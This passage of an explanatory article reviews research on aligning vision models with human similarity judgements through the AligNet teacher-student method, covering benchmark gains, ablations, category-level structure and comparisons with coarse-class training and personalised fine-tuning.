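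Mahner and colleagues later compared nine of the released AligNet models with their original versions. The AligNet models averaged 57.9% accuracy on odd-one-out choices, compared with 48.0% for the originals. They also predicted activity in IT, a brain area involved in recognising objects, somewhat better. In eight of the nine models, the dimensions became more like those of other vision models.

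### New categories and difficult pictures

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether matching people's judgements made models worse at recognising things. They froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its representations, using one labelled example per class. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. DINOv2 became 2.7 times as accurate on a dataset of cat and dog breeds.

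The BREEDS benchmarks test broad categories more directly. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and schnauzers and then have to recognise poodles and German shepherds as dogs. AligNet improved every kind of model on all four BREEDS benchmarks. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to get wrong but people find easier, it improved every model in the main comparison, by 5.6 percentage points on average and 9.5 at most.

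Other tests showed smaller benefits. The SigLIP models got slightly worse at recognising distorted pictures and artistic renditions such as sketches. SigLIP2, a newer and stronger model, gained almost nothing on a group of harder ImageNet tests and did worse on some. Among models trained on labels, larger ones benefited more. With ten examples per class, the average gain was 2.4 points for ViT-S and 8.3 for ViT-L. The method therefore seems most useful for big models that learned from labels alone, and may help less as the starting models improve.

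### The part that people played

People judged only the 1,854 photographs in THINGS, and a model answered every triplet that the students learned from. The comparison with the unfitted teacher therefore matters, because the two versions differ only in whether people's judgements shaped the teacher.

People's judgements made a small difference to learning from one example. The version with the fitted teacher did better in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, but the two versions differed much less from each other than AligNet did from the original models. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that AligNet's gains on this task came largely from the teacher model and the training method.

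They suggest that people's judgements mattered more on BREEDS, because even the teacher improved when they fine-tuned it on its own answers, and some students did better than the teacher on one benchmark. This is weak evidence, because BREEDS and the fine-tuning both used ImageNet photographs, so some of the improvement may have come from training on similar images.

Random triplets led to much worse one-shot accuracy than triplets based on clusters. Triplets with two images from one ImageNet class and one from another worked just as well as the cluster-based ones, so a team that already has labels could skip the clustering.

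Training the students directly on people's answers did not help. Muttenthaler and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv1 and a SigLIP model on THINGS with many settings, and in almost every case one-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell below the original model's. AligNet models even predicted the THINGS answers better than models trained on those answers. The small number of photographs in THINGS may be only part of the reason, since AligNet kept most of its benefit with a hundredth of its images, or about 13,000. They also point to the choice of triplets and to the use of probabilities instead of single answers.

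### Movement toward a hierarchy

The strongest evidence that people's judgements changed how the models organise categories comes from distances between images. Muttenthaler and colleagues grouped ImageNet photographs by category level and measured how the distance between images in each kind of pair changed during fine-tuning. The table shows the changes for ViT-B in standard deviations, where a negative number means that the images moved closer together relative to other pairs.

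| Pair of images | AligNet | Unfitted teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Same subordinate category, such as two poodles | −1.7 | +1.8 |
| Same basic category, such as a poodle and a golden retriever | −1.5 | +1.4 |
| Same superordinate category, such as a poodle and an owl | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Different superordinate categories, such as an owl and a truck | +0.4 | −0.1 |

With AligNet, the movement followed the levels in order. With the unfitted teacher, photographs of the same kind of thing moved apart, apparently because of superficial differences. Among the pairs on which the two versions disagreed most, the version with the unfitted teacher separated photographs of red pandas or golf carts over differences such as colour versus black and white.

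The team then asked 49 people to rate the similarity of 200 pairs of photographs for which the two versions gave very different similarities. Each pair came from a single ImageNet category. All 49 people gave higher average ratings to the pairs that AligNet treated as more similar. People's ratings correlated at 0.64 with AligNet's similarities and at −0.12 with the other version's. But the team had told people to judge content and ignore superficial visual features, which favoured AligNet. People asked to judge appearance might have answered differently.

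Lampinen and Greff write that the method organises a model's representations by human conceptual hierarchies "without being explicitly supervised to do so", and the Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* describes the transfer as happening "without explicit hierarchical training". The student models were never shown a category tree, but every triplet contained two images from one group and one from another, which is already a simple two-level hierarchy. The Nature paper acknowledges that both this sampling and the teacher's answers build in some of the structure.

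The hierarchy in the table also came from WordNet. The team took the basic and superordinate categories from it, choosing ones that fitted earlier psychological work, and did not ask people to group the photographs. The result therefore shows that people's odd-one-out answers moved the model towards an expert hierarchy, even though the answers contained no WordNet categories. It cannot show whether people would have drawn a different hierarchy, or whether the model moved even more towards that one. Average distances also do not show that the model's categories form a tree.

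### Eight classes and no judgements

Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, obtained human-like similarities without training on anyone's similarity judgements. They instead trained networks from scratch to sort ImageNet photographs into a few very broad classes.

They derived the classes from an existing model, such as CLIP. They found the direction in which its representations of the photographs varied most, and split the photographs into two equal halves along it. They repeated this with the next most important directions. With n splits, each photograph falls into one of

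2ⁿ classes

so three splits give eight. A new network then learned to predict the class of each photograph, with no information about how the classes related.

Mehta and Bonner found that networks trained on as few as eight broad classes matched people's similarity judgements in THINGS substantially better than the same network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The networks trained on broad classes also scored highest in a comparison with many widely used models, including CLIP and DINOv3. Mehta and Bonner did not fit the networks to people's answers before scoring them, so flexible fitting can't explain the result.

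The networks matched brain activity poorly when the researchers split the photographs into broad classes by raw pixel values, which mostly reflect features such as brightness and contrast. Broad WordNet categories and handmade distinctions worked better, giving results similar to those from the CLIP classes. People contributed indirectly to all three, by writing the captions that CLIP learned from, compiling WordNet or choosing the distinctions.

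This suggests that a model may not need millions of odd-one-out answers to learn a human-like arrangement of broad categories. It fits the finding that label-trained models improved a lot on broad triplets even with an unfitted teacher, and the earlier success of networks trained on basic-level labels. The scores are not directly comparable with AligNet's because Mehta and Bonner correlated whole tables of similarities, while AligNet's scores on THINGS and Levels are shares of correct odd-one-out choices.

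The two approaches may also suit different purposes. Training a network only to sort photographs into eight classes does little to teach it the difference between two breeds of terrier. AligNet starts with a model that may already distinguish them and penalises it for changing too much. A developer who needs both broad and narrow categories would want to know how the networks trained on eight classes perform on Levels' within-class and boundary triplets.

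### Context, individuals and mistakes

The first of three limits that Muttenthaler and colleagues list for their work is that AligNet gives each pair of images a single similarity, regardless of context. The context images that Born and colleagues used also helped AligNet models, so fine-tuning on average judgements evidently had not removed the need for context.

*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) describes another way to supply context, in which the user states in words which aspect of the images to compare. The researchers fine-tuned a vision-language model to make these comparisons. On a separate benchmark for finding images that share a particular attribute or object, the fine-tuned model did better than the original and about as well as a method trained for that benchmark.

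The second limit is that people and cultures judge similarity differently. THINGS pools many people's answers, so the teacher learns an average. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) tested a personal alternative with models that predict brain activity from pictures. Fine-tuning on a person's own similarity judgements raised agreement with that person by 190% on average, compared with 119% for fine-tuning on a population's judgements. The models also became slightly worse at predicting brain activity, by 9.2% and 7.1%. The difference in agreement between the two versions suggests that averaging loses information about individuals, although percentage gains look large when the starting agreement is low. Collecting enough answers from each user would be a burden for most applications.

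The third limit is that human judgement contains errors and contradictions, so matching it perfectly may not be desirable. AligNet could spread these errors widely. If people group dolphins with sharks because of their shape, a teacher that has learned this will repeat it in every relevant triplet, and the students will learn it from photographs that no person ever judged. The teacher also adds its own errors, since it still gets some fairly clear-cut triplets wrong. The loss does not distinguish either kind of error from useful knowledge, so the developers would have to check a sample of the teacher's answers for errors before training the students.
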